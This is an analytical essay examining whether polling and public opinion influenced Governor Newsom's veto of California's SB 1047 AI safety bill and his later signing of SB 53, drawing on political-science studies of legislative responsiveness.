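However, the votes are weaker evidence for Arnold's argument than they appear. Democrats held large majorities in both houses, and many Democratic legislators favour regulating big companies regardless of polls. They might have passed the bill without considering how voters would later react.

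### How often policy follows the majority

The best-known measurement of whether American state laws match public opinion is Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips's "The Democratic Deficit in the States" (2012), which covers 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. National polls rarely include enough people from a small state to measure opinion there, so Lax and Phillips used the national data to estimate what people of each age, sex, race and education level thought in each state. They weighted these estimates by each group's share of the state's population, then compared the result with the state's actual law.

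Policy matched the majority's preference only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Opinion could still have had influence, because states where more people wanted a policy were much more likely to have it. Both findings would hold if, for example, every state adopted a policy only when at least 65 per cent of its people wanted it. Policy would then follow opinion closely from one state to the next, but a state with 60 per cent support would not have the policy its majority wanted.

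SB 1047 would have been a borderline case in that imaginary country. In the California polls that were not obviously one-sided, between 57 and 70 per cent of respondents supported it, which is a majority but not an overwhelming one. Real states have no fixed threshold, and other factors affect the chance that a majority gets what it wants.

Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched public opinion more often on prominent issues. Prominence was one of the strongest influences they found, along with term limits and how professional the legislature was. They measured it by newspaper coverage, which would be misleading for SB 1047. The bill received a great deal of coverage for state legislation because famous scientists, billionaires and members of Congress argued about it, but it was prominent among people who follow politics and technology and hardly at all among voters in general.

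*Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up to Lax and Phillips, covers seven prominent policies on health care and immigration. It confirms that state policy still often departs from majority opinion, but it also finds that states were more likely to change a policy to match opinion when the majority was larger, even after accounting for the previous policy. Voters already knew and cared about these subjects, so a large majority on an obscure AI bill may have less influence on legislation.

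Matsusaka (2025) used referendum results instead of polls to measure public opinion. He compared each legislator's vote on a law with how the majority in their district later voted on it in a referendum. The two matched 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A referendum is a better test of opinion than a survey in one respect, because voters have had a campaign in which to think about the law and their votes decide whether it stands. But opponents tend to force referendums on laws they believe they can defeat, so these laws are probably more controversial than most.

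All the survey-based comparisons share a problem that Hill and Huber identified. Researchers treat a survey answer about a bill as the vote the respondent would cast in the legislature, but legislators know things that respondents don't, such as which party supports the bill. When Hill and Huber gave some respondents this kind of information in three survey experiments, those respondents' preferences on the bills changed materially and became less centrist. Some of the apparent gap between the public and its representatives may therefore come from asking people to vote on bills they know little about.

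Support in the joint poll fell once respondents knew who was on each side, which supports the same conclusion. A legislator who voted no disagreed with the 62 per cent who backed the bill after a short description, but it is less clear how much she would have disagreed with her constituents if they had known as much as she did.

### What happens when politicians see the polls

Legislators can follow public opinion only if they know what it is, and they often misjudge it. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) surveyed 3,765 politicians about what their constituents thought on nine issues. In both 2012 and 2014, state politicians of both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. Researchers later found the same bias among representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

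If politicians' tendency to overestimate how conservative voters are extends to AI, California legislators would have underestimated support for SB 1047, since regulating companies is usually the less conservative position and Democrats liked the bill much more than Republicans did. This is a guess, because Broockman and Skovron did their surveys long before state legislatures were debating frontier models. Legislators who have no settled idea of what voters think about AI may not be biased in any direction, and may instead believe whoever visits their offices.

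Two teams have tested whether good polls help legislators follow their constituents' opinions. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) asked 10,690 New Mexico residents about spending proposals by the governor, who had called a special session for the summer of 2008. They sent each district's results to half of the legislature, chosen at random. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents than the half who received nothing. Because the selection was random, the information probably caused the difference.

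Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, ran two larger experiments and found almost the opposite. They invited 2,346 legislators to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, built from a large 2016 national survey. Despite extensive efforts to reach them, 11 per cent opened it in one study and 2.3 per cent in the other. The legislators who did look were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

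| | Butler and Nickerson | Kalla and Porter |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the poll | The governor's current spending proposals | Salient policies in a 2016 national survey |
| How legislators got the results | The researchers sent them | Legislators had to open a dashboard |
| What the researchers measured | Votes | Accuracy of beliefs about constituents |
| Result | Votes moved towards district opinion | Few looked, and beliefs did not improve |

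The two results conflict less than they seem to. The New Mexico figures concerned a decision legislators were about to make, while the dashboard covered issues on which many legislators may have had no vote coming up, and so less reason to make time for it. A poll is also easier to ignore when a legislator has to click on a link to see it than when her own district's numbers are in front of her.

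Low use of the dashboard would also have hidden almost any effect on legislators as a whole. If 11 per cent of those invited look at the figures, the average effect across everyone invited is only about a ninth of the effect on those who looked. But low use cannot be the full explanation, because even the legislators who looked did not become more accurate. Some may have glanced at the numbers and forgotten them, or trusted their own impressions more than a stranger's estimate.

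The New Mexico experiment was also small. The legislature has 112 members, so each group had at most 56. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, chance alone can produce a difference of almost 19 points when votes are close to evenly split. The true effect could be much smaller than Butler and Nickerson found.

Alexander Coppock reanalysed the experiment in 2014 and concluded that legislators who received the results had passed them on to like-minded colleagues, which would make the total effect nearly twice as big. He then found a mistake in his computer code and withdrew the claim in a correction (*Information Spillovers*, 2016), writing that there was insufficient evidence that hearing about the results indirectly had changed anyone's behaviour.

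Like the New Mexico survey, the polls on SB 1047 concerned a bill that legislators were about to vote on. They were less useful to legislators, though, because they measured opinion across the state but had too few respondents to measure it in each district. Butler and Nickerson's survey averaged about 150 people in each of the 70 districts in New Mexico's lower house, which gives a margin of error of about ±8 points in an average district. AIPI's polls of 1,000 people averaged 12 or 13 in each of California's 80 Assembly districts, which gives a margin of about ±28 points, even before weighting.

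Legislators also had good reason to distrust the polls. The New Mexico figures came from academics with nothing to gain from the governor's proposals, but most of the figures on SB 1047 came from the campaigns for and against the bill. Legislators who wanted to vote yes could cite AIPI, and those who wanted to vote no could cite the Chamber, so neither group had to change its mind.

### Whether people vote on AI

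AIPI, one of the poll sponsors, ended its early August 2024 release by describing its mission. It wrote that politicians had an incentive to support a slowdown in AI because strong majorities of voters wanted one, but conceded that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics" because the technology had so far had only moderate effects. Politicians have much less incentive to follow an opinion that voters do not act on, so the concession weakens a good part of the argument.

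Polls from that summer support AIPI's claim. UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, asked Latino voters about their priorities between 5 and 23 August, while the Chamber and AIPI were producing their rival results. AI was not among the top five in California, which were inflation, housing, jobs and wages, immigration, and gun violence (UnidosUS, 2024). The California sample covers only about 300 people, all Latino, so it can't give an exact ranking for the state, but nothing suggests that other Californians put AI far higher.

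In the Chamber poll, 87 per cent of likely voters had recently heard a lot or some about AI. But people can follow a subject in the news, worry about it and still choose their legislator for other reasons.

Two years later AI was much more prominent in politics, but voters were still far more concerned about the economy. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). When voters had to name the single most important issue facing the country, about four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves roughly three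 in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI.

AI looks far more important when pollsters ask a different kind of question. In the exit poll reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters said a major factor in their vote was AI data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Big majorities opposed having one built in their own community.

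However, voters can name as many major factors as they like. In the same exit poll, CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. A little over half is modest by comparison. It shows that many people had the subject in mind when they voted, which would have been surprising in 2024, but it does not show that the subject decided their choice.

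Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates. CBS News wrote that opposition to data centres benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted Democratic, but many of them would have done so anyway. To show that the issue won votes, a pollster would have to find people who changed sides or turned out because of it.

Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres a central part of their campaigns, which suggests they thought voters cared about the subject. Their victories don't prove them right, since both were Democrats running in a year when the president's approval stood at 38 per cent.

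Data centres are also a very different subject from the one in SB 1047, and neither that bill nor SB 53 addressed where companies put them. Earlier CBS News polling linked opposition to data centres with worries about the environment and resource use, although more people thought a data centre would help local tax revenue than thought it would hurt it. The burdens fall on particular places, and residents can see the building. In Wilson's terms, these residents have a concentrated interest, which gives them a reason to organise that people facing a small risk of a distant catastrophe do not have.

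By late 2026, some Americans were voting on AI, mainly because of data centers near their homes. There is much less evidence that they voted on safety rules for frontier developers. There is even less evidence for California, since CBS News singled out states with competitive Senate races and California had no Senate race that year.

Arnold's legislator would still have more to worry about than in 2024. CBS News found that most voters now thought AI did more harm than good, and that the same voters opposed data centres. A challenger attacking a vote against AI safety rules would no longer first have to explain why anyone should care about AI.

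## Whether the veto shows that public opinion did not matter

By the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, all but one of the published polls on the bill had found more people for it than against it. Many supporters concluded that voters' views had counted for nothing. Few of them set out the reasoning in full, but it runs like this:

1. Most Californians favoured SB 1047.
2. Newsom knew that they did.
3. A governor who heeded public opinion would therefore have signed it.
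4. He vetoed it.
5. So public opinion did not matter.

Only the fourth step is beyond dispute. The first is true in a limited sense, since about six in ten Californians backed the bill after reading a short description with arguments from both sides. Part of the disagreement about the veto is whether that counts as favouring a bill that many of them had probably never heard of.

### What Newsom knew about the polls

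Newsom's staff almost certainly saw the polls. Politico's California newsletter had covered both AIPI's results and the Chamber's. Economic Security Project Action had paid YouGov to ask voters a question that named Newsom and asked whether he should sign the bill. On the day of the veto, the Fortune article *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that nearly 80 per cent of voters nationally supported the bill.

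That doesn't mean he believed the figures. Anyone following the polls had also seen the Chamber's poll, and almost every favourable result came from the bill's supporters. The press did not treat the majority as settled either. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) described the public as "torn". It cited a national Pew survey from the year before, in which 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, rather than any of the polls on SB 1047.

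Newsom did not mention the polls in his veto message, the accompanying press release, or the remarks from that month that the Los Angeles Times quoted. In the message, Newsom (2024) used "the public" to mean people whom the state must protect, and he never referred to what they wanted. Later interviews or private papers might still show that he or his aides discussed the polls.

His remarks do show whose opinions he was hearing. In mid-September he told the Los Angeles Times that he had stood backstage at a conference while two leading figures in AI argued over whether he should sign. He said of the bill that "it depends on who the last person on the call was", and that it had "divided so many folks". The researchers, companies and Democratic politicians who could get him on the phone were more divided than the public, which polling showed had a three-to-one majority.

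His office does cite polls when they help him. In August 2025, the California Governor's Office (2025) cited a new poll as evidence that Californians "strongly support" his housing reforms. A governor about to veto a popular bill has no reason to mention its popularity, so we would expect his silence in 2024 whether or not he had considered the polls.

### What follows from one veto

The third step of the argument equates heeding public opinion with obeying it. A governor can give the public's view some weight and still veto a bill because other considerations outweigh it. The veto does show that Newsom does not sign every bill that a majority supports in a poll, but hardly anyone believed he did.

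How far the veto should change anyone's mind about a weaker kind of influence depends on how likely it was in each case. Let V be the veto, N the possibility that Newsom gave public opinion no weight, and S the possibility that he gave it some. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

P(N | V) = P(V | N) × P(N) / [P(V | N) × P(N) + P(V | S) × P(S)].

Suppose that, before the decision, the governor seemed equally likely to ignore public opinion or to give it some weight. Suppose he would veto a bill with this much industry opposition 70 per cent of the time if he ignored opinion, and 50 per cent of the time if he gave it some weight. The veto then raises the probability that he ignored opinion from 50 per cent to 0.35/0.60, or about 58 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the veto can be strong evidence that he ignored opinion only if a governor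 who gave it some weight would almost certainly have signed, which is hard to believe when Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi all opposed the bill.

Measuring Newsom's responsiveness to public opinion would require comparing many bills that faced similar opposition but had different levels of public support. If he vetoed 40 per cent of the unpopular bills and 20 per cent of the popular ones, opinion would matter a good deal, but one in five popular bills would still fail. SB 1047 could have been one of those. A single veto shows that a majority of this size was not enough this time, but there are several possible explanations.

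### Whether anybody was demanding the bill

One explanation is that the support was too weak to count as a demand. People approved of a description that a pollster showed them, but most then took no action. Calls and petitions are a rough check on how strongly people felt, because they take more effort than answering a poll.

The bill's co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, reported in their joint release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that over 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign. They also reported that over 7,000 people had signed a petition run by the advocacy group Accountable Tech. These are the campaign's own counts, and the co-sponsors did not say how many of the signers lived in California or how many had also called.

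About 12.8 million people voted in the 2021 election on whether to remove Newsom from office, according to Ballotpedia's *Gavin Newsom*. There was about one caller for every 3,200 of those voters, and one signer for every 1,800. Even if nobody both called and signed, and all of them were Californian voters, the two groups together would be less than 0.1 per cent of that electorate. If 62 per cent of those voters supported the bill, as in the joint poll, about one supporter in 2,000 called.

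The calls were part of an organized campaign. *Join the SB 1047 coalition*, a campaign web page, gave visitors the governor's number, the menu options to press, and a script praising his record on climate change and marriage equality. Politicians know that campaigns do this and tend to discount identical messages, though a person who reads a script has still taken the trouble to call.

The 4,000 calls may have been a lot for a technical bill. September had 19 working days before the veto, so the governor's office would have taken about 210 calls a day for SB 1047. The co-sponsors didn't say how many calls the office normally received or how many people called to ask for a veto. Comparing the calls with the size of the electorate is also harsh, because hardly any bill gets one voter in a hundred to contact the governor. The numbers show that the organised part of the support was small, but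 not that everyone else was indifferent.

The bill's opponents could press their case with far fewer people. According to the Los Angeles Times, Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2024, on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. Venture capitalists hired lobbyists who knew Newsom personally, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to him asking for a veto.

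The co-sponsors blurred the difference between answering a poll and taking part in a campaign. In the same release, they listed "77% of California voters" as part of the "broad bipartisan coalition" behind the bill, alongside the state legislature and the employees of AI companies. That figure comes from Binder's May poll, whose question was one-sided.

### Popular, but safe to veto

A second explanation is that Californians wanted the bill but Newsom had nothing to lose by vetoing it. California limits its governors to two terms, and he had won his second in 2022, so voters who resented the veto could not vote against him in another election for governor.

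Newsom would need money and a national reputation if he ran for president. In *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), an analysis for Politico, Jeremy White and Lara Korte quoted Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener. She said that angering "a lot of tech donors" was "a scary thing" for somebody considering a presidential run. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. Stewart's old job gives her a reason to blame the donors, and donations made three years earlier don't prove that the donors bought the veto. But nobody has pointed to a comparable group of voters or donors who would have punished Newsom for it.

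In Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, Shakeel Hashim agreed that presidential ambitions explained the decision but thought that Newsom "may have made a grave miscalculation". He wrote that voters had indicated they would hold the governor personally responsible if AI caused a catastrophe. This is Arnold's argument about the opinions voters might form later. The risk to Newsom was real, but it depended on a disaster that might never happen and on voters tracing it to a bill from years before, whereas the donors' displeasure would have been immediate.

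The first two explanations both predict a veto and little protest, so the events of September 2024 can't show which is right. They differ on what would happen if voters started paying attention to AI. If the support was shallow, some of it could turn into opposition once people heard more about the costs. If it was real but politicians could safely ignore it, more attention should make them give the same majority more weight.

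### What the legislature's votes show

Public opinion may have influenced the legislature but not the governor. The bill passed by large majorities despite opposition from a rich industry, as one would expect if legislators were listening to voters, but the dates of the votes make this explanation less convincing. Bustamante gives the vote counts in a note for a European database of media law.

| Vote in 2024 | For and against | Share of all seats in favour | Polls on the bill by then |
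|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 21 May | 32 to 1 | 80% | None published |
| Assembly, 28 August | 48 to 16 | 60% | Binder, three from AIPI, the Chamber |
| Senate, 29 August | 30 to 9 | 75% | The same five |

The Senate passed the bill by its widest margin, 32 to 1, in May, while Binder was still conducting the first poll by phone. By the last vote, four polls had found strong support, and nine senators opposed the bill. The industry's summer campaign probably explains most of that increase, and the polls may have kept it from being larger. But the polls cannot explain the May vote. Senators who were following public opinion then must have relied on a general sense that people were wary of AI.

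They may not have needed even that, because California's large Democratic majorities often pass a colleague's bill by margins like these. The votes would be better evidence if SB 1047 had passed by wider margins than other equally contested bills.

The same legislature rejected a bill against discrimination by AI systems that year. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that nearly 100 companies had opposed it, including a health insurer, a dating app and a drug maker. Wiener's bill had not faced such broad opposition. Miller (2025), in *Tech industry successfully blocks ambitious California AI bill*, reported that several more AI bills failed in 2025 after concerted industry opposition. The range of businesses a bill would affect may therefore explain whether it passes better than its popularity does, though nobody seems to have polled the discrimination bill in a way that allows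 a direct comparison.

The best evidence that the polls had influence would be legislators citing them as a reason for their votes. Senator Scott Wiener cited them repeatedly. On the day of the veto, his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* again claimed bipartisan public support and added that technology workers supported the bill even more than the general public did. But Wiener wrote the bill and would have voted for it anyway. Recordings of the floor debates would show whether any undecided member mentioned a poll. The Chamber evidently thought that polls could sway a few members, since it promoted its own just before the final votes.

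Overriding the veto required a two-thirds vote in both houses, or 27 votes in the Senate, where the bill had received 30, and 54 in the Assembly, where it had received 48. The legislature did not override it, although six more Assembly votes would have been enough. Members who feared their voters on this issue might have attempted an override. But the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* described an override as difficult and unusual, so the lack of one is weak evidence about this bill in particular.

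### What the veto message conceded

Public opinion may also have affected how Newsom explained his veto. He rejected the arguments, made by many opponents, that catastrophic risk was speculative and that national security was a matter for the federal government. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences, and that a "California-only approach" might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

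On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced the working group that would propose new guardrails. California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) mentioned the veto in its opening paragraph as one item among several, then cited 17 AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, although the list at the end contains 18. Many of these laws deal with harms that are easy to picture, such as deepfakes in elections, sexual images of real people and digital copies of actors.

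This is how a politician might veto a bill if he thought that most people wanted AI regulated and didn't much mind which law did it. The bill's opponents seem to have reasoned similarly. They subtitled their *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto "Call to Raise the Bar on AI Safety Laws to Higher Standards in California". They would have had little reason to present a veto as a step towards stronger safety laws if the public had been hostile to regulation or had not cared about it.

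Some evidence points the other way. Newsom ordered state agencies to study the risks of AI in September 2023, five months before Wiener introduced the bill and eight months before the first poll on it, so the concern in the veto message was at least partly his own. He also seems to write this way about other subjects. The day before, he vetoed a bill requiring a human operator in self-driving lorries. The Teamsters union claimed that the "vast majority" of Californians were on its side there too. In that message he again refused to choose between protecting workers and encouraging innovation, calling the choice a "false binary".

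One difference between the two vetoes is evidence against the idea that Newsom was anxious to satisfy the public. He said he had offered amendments to the truck bill, but Wiener complained that the governor raised his objections to SB 1047 only after the session, when it was too late to change the text. A governor who wanted to give voters a safety law that year could have negotiated one in August.

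Supporters of SB 1047 dismissed the working group as a way to shelve the issue. Teri Olle told Politico's White and Korte that she doubted anything meaningful would come of it, because people who had spoken against the bill would be in charge. More came of the promise to legislate than she expected, since Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. If worry about public opinion motivated the promise, then opinion influenced policy through the veto, slowly and in a weaker form. But a wish to stay on good terms with the legislature would explain the promise just as well.

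### Whether Newsom simply disagreed with the bill

The last explanation is the one Newsom gave, that SB 1047 was a bad way to reach a good goal. The bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, so it might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and burden harmless uses of large ones. He also feared it would give the public "a false sense of security".

Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Those complaints are compatible, because a badly drawn boundary can leave out dangerous models and include safe ones. The veto message is harder to reconcile with Newsom's earlier remarks. Onstage on 17 September with the chief executive of Salesforce, a close friend, he talked mainly about competition. He said that the state dominated the industry and that signing "the wrong bills" over a few years could do it profound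 damage. That worry takes up part of one sentence in the message, where the main objection is that the bill was too narrow, though opponents had hardly ever asked for a broader one.

Still, Newsom's preference for innovation was old and well documented. He published a book on technology in government in 2013, and has said that his interest in politics came partly from his annoyance at a rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. He did not need to be bribed or frightened into doubting a technology bill. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, pointed out to White and Korte that the technology industry also drives the largest swings in the state's income tax revenue. Protecting that revenue serves something voters care about, even if the pollsters didn't ask them about it.

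He also defied the industry that year by signing a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children, which trade groups for Meta, Google and Amazon opposed. His office cited his child-protection laws when responding to the suggestion that he was too slow to regulate. He may have signed the law because he judged each bill on its merits, but the explanation about electoral risk fits just as well, since parents notice what social media does to their children, while almost nobody pays attention to a safety protocol for a model still in training.

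Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, accepted the stated reasons for the veto. They wrote that Newsom supported the bill's aims and concluded that a different approach was needed. They described Californians as feeling "a mix of worry and guarded optimism" about AI, which does not amount to a demand that he sign any particular bill. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in Communications of the ACM, likewise treats the veto as a judgment on the arguments. The column lists AIPI's 65 per cent among the points in the bill's favour but does not mention the public when explaining Newsom's decision.

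### What commentators inferred from the polls

Garrison Lovely used the polls to argue most directly that the veto was a failure of democracy. In The Guardian he asked why Newsom would "buck the popular bill" and answered that the industry had fought it fiercely, through lobbyists close to the governor and members of Congress who had taken its money. He thought that the state's legislators were "genuinely reflecting – or even moderating" what their constituents wanted, so in his view public opinion counted in the legislature and lost only at the last stage. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) made a stronger claim in its headline and called the veto the result of an industry "pressure campaign".

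Hashim wrote more bluntly that Newsom had ignored his constituents. Like Lovely, he showed that powerful people had lobbied hard and that Newsom had reasons to please them. Neither could show that Newsom would have signed the bill without that lobbying, and his long record of worrying about innovation makes that uncertain.

Two widely read bloggers on the supporters' side used the polls in different ways. The first considered the average Californian the bill's most important supporter and said this support helped it pass the legislature. He attributed the veto to favours owed to donors. The second called the bill very popular but conceded that most voters hadn't thought about it and didn't much care. Dean Ball had suggested that Newsom chose to veto the bill on a Sunday with a San Francisco 49ers game to attract as little notice as possible. The second blogger agreed and argued that Newsom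 did this because he knew people liked the bill.

If that is right, it supports the second step of the argument but weakens the conclusion, because a governor who hides an unpopular decision is worried about what people think. However, he announced the SB 1047 veto in a long press release, and the timing has a more ordinary explanation. His deadline was the next day, and he had vetoed the lorry bill on the Saturday.

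Opponents who welcomed the veto mostly did not mention public opinion. Pelosi thanked Newsom for protecting small entrepreneurs and academics. Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, praised his leadership. Lovely reported that opponents had dismissed the favourable polls as biased, and that prominent opponents had claimed "literally no one wants this". The Chamber's own poll contradicts that claim.

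Ball could not dismiss the polls as easily, because he had helped write one two weeks earlier. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, he called the decision wise because the bill tried to do too much at once. Of its major provisions, he wrote, only liability had received much public debate, and the duty on data centres to check their customers had received almost none. The polls support him on that point. When AIPI asked about tracking the customers of cloud companies, 31 per cent of respondents were unsure. Ball took Newsom's promise of further regulation seriously and expected California to remain the main arena for it. He did not dispute that most voters in his own poll had backed the bill, but he did not think their preference settled whether it was a good law.

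## Polling on SB 53 and on later attempts to weaken it

SB 53 reached Newsom's desk in September 2025. Neither side seems to have published a poll on the bill before he signed it, whereas the previous year the two sides had published competing polls. Either side may have polled privately, because campaigns also commission surveys for their own use.

Both sides had less to gain from polling than in 2024. Bold Decision's poll had described a new state agency and fines for small start-ups, whereas SB 53 created no new regulator and placed its heavier duties on developers with revenues above $500 million. The Chamber of Commerce was also seeking amendments this time instead of trying to defeat the bill. Supporters could keep citing their 2024 results. Because legislators were still changing the text in September, a summer poll might have described provisions that the final bill lacked, such as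 the yearly audits. A supporter may also have run a poll and disliked the result, though this seems unlikely because a stricter bill had polled so well.

A poll did exist for a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reports that 84 per cent of respondents supported it in June 2025, but does not give the question's wording alongside the figure. Support that high could come from a question that, like Binder's, gave no arguments against the bill.

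### What general surveys found in 2025

Two surveys that year asked Californians about AI regulation in general. The larger was the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), for which YouGov questioned 1,601 adults in English and Spanish between 27 June and 24 July. It reported a margin of error of ±3.4 points, which is what a simple random sample of about 830 people would give.

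Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed with the statement closest to SB 53, that the government should require AI companies to run safety tests on their most advanced systems and set out in detail how they would prevent harm. If the percentages are of the whole sample, 57 per cent agreed strongly. Asking people whether they agree with a statement encourages agreement, and this statement mentioned no cost.

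Another question did include a trade-off: 53 per cent strongly agreed that safety should take priority over innovation, and 3 per cent strongly disagreed. Sixty-six per cent of respondents also considered AI important to the state's economic growth and competitiveness.

Most of what they supported was in both bills.

| Proposal in the Carnegie survey | Support (%) | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
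| Required safety tests and a detailed plan to prevent harm | 77 | Yes | Mostly, through published frameworks and risk assessments |
| Protection for whistleblowers at technology companies who report illegal uses of AI | 79 | Yes, for employees of frontier developers | Yes, for employees responsible for safety |
| A public computing cluster | 45 | Yes | Yes |

If anything, the statement about testing fits SB 1047 better, because that bill set a safety standard that models had to meet before release. In May 2024, Binder had also found 77 per cent support for a testing requirement. He interviewed likely voters and Carnegie surveyed all adults, so the exact match is partly luck, but the figures give no sign that Californians' support for such rules rose or fell between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53.

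The Carnegie Endowment was connected to the policy it was asking about through its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group. The group published its final report ten days before the interviews began. Klaus and colleagues wrote that their team alone decided the questions, after taking comments from advisers in government, industry and civil society. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the work. Carnegie's report came out on 9 October, ten days after Newsom signed SB 53, so its publication could not have influenced his decision.

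Some results were awkward for supporters of a law on catastrophic risk. When respondents chose the AI risks that worried them most, 72 per cent included privacy, 65 per cent spam or fraud, and 61 per cent cybersecurity. Only 38 per cent included the use of AI to build or obtain chemical, biological or radiological weapons, the example pollsters had used most often to explain SB 1047. Klaus and colleagues could not tell whether the low figure for weapons reflected a considered judgment or showed that people knew little about the danger.

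The report also contains a mistake in its figures for the share of Californians who agreed that making AI safe requires a nationwide effort. It gives 67 per cent overall, but 97 per cent for people aged 45 and over and 69 per cent for younger people. The overall figure cannot be lower than the figures for both groups. The error does not affect the question about testing, but it is a reason to treat the report's subgroup results with care.

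The other survey was the California AI Compass. Diffusion, a research firm, conducted it from 29 April to 8 May 2025 with TechEquity Collaborative, Lake Research Partners and Voss Strategy. The sample consisted of 1,000 Californians and 400 additional Black, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and "tech-savvy" adults. TechEquity campaigns for regulation of the technology industry, and its chief advocacy officer also advised Carnegie, so the two surveys were not completely independent.

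Seventy per cent of respondents said strong laws were needed to make companies produce safe AI because voluntary guidelines were not enough. Eighteen per cent preferred to trust companies to innovate responsibly without government interference. These two options leave out much of the middle ground, including SB 53 itself, which lets companies write their own safety frameworks but requires them to publish and follow them. Someone who wanted "strong laws" might have liked SB 53 or considered it far too weak.

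Diffusion argued that support for regulation was not "a product of ignorance", because it held steady or rose when respondents received more information. Support for privacy protections, for example, rose from 81 to 86 per cent. But respondents to Binder's poll for SB 1047's supporters had also become more favourable after hearing more about the bill. To rule out ignorance, a pollster would have to tell people what each policy would cost and what its critics said, and find that they still supported it.

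The privacy figure also concerns a subject that SB 53 hardly touches. The agenda Diffusion drew from its research covered privacy, discrimination, jobs and politicians' independence from the industry. A legislator could have acted on all four without regulating frontier models.

A legislator can infer from general surveys like these that voters will probably be receptive at first to a bill on AI safety. But the surveys don't measure whether voters prefer SB 53 to a stricter bill, a federal law or no new law. To find that out, a pollster would have to describe the options and ask people to choose.

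### The same opinion and a different decision

Public support for regulating AI was high both when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and when he signed SB 53 in September 2025, so it cannot by itself explain why he treated the bills differently. SB 53 was milder, followed the advice of Newsom's own panel, and faced weaker opposition.

However, something that stays the same can still affect both decisions. Suppose that a governor signs a bill when

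M + B > C,

where M is how good he thinks the bill is, B is what he gains by pleasing the majority, and C is the political cost of offending its opponents. Suppose B is 2 in both years. If M was 1 and C was 5 in 2024, he vetoed the bill because 3 is less than 5. If M was 2 and C was 3 in 2025, he signed because 4 is more than 3. The change came entirely from M and C, but without the 2 points from public opinion he would have vetoed SB 53 as well.

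With other numbers, public opinion makes no difference. If Newsom liked SB 53 enough for M to be 4, he would have signed it even if B had been zero. Nobody can observe these quantities, and the two decisions are consistent with both sets of numbers. Telling them apart would require a bill as mild as SB 53, with the same weak opposition, that the public disliked or had no view on.

New York provides a third decision, but not that test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to The New Republic, its sponsors had wanted penalties of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million to bring the bill closer to California's law. In both states, a popular proposal became law after legislators made it less costly for the companies. Public support may have kept legislators working on the proposal, while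 industry resistance may have determined how strict the law would be. But Hochul had California's example to follow, so her decision was not independent.

### Whether a second veto would have cost more

Supporters of SB 1047 could argue that public opinion affected SB 53 through the earlier veto. Newsom had rejected a bill that most voters liked, saying that he wanted safety rules but not these ones, and he had promised something better. If he had given the same explanation a year later for vetoing a much milder bill, voters might have concluded that he did not want any safety rules.

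A second veto would have been harder to explain even if the polls had shown an evenly divided public. In 2024 Newsom had complained that that year's bill lacked an empirical basis, and he could hardly say the same of one based on his experts' report. He would also have been rejecting the advice of a panel he had chosen himself to help him keep his promise.

Public opinion could have made a second veto more embarrassing for Newsom in two ways. It may have led him to make the promise that a second veto would have broken, although his interest in AI risks went back to 2023. People who remembered the first veto could also have held the second against him, but this was unlikely, because voters had not visibly punished him for the first. Most had probably never heard of it, so they would not have seen another veto as a broken promise.

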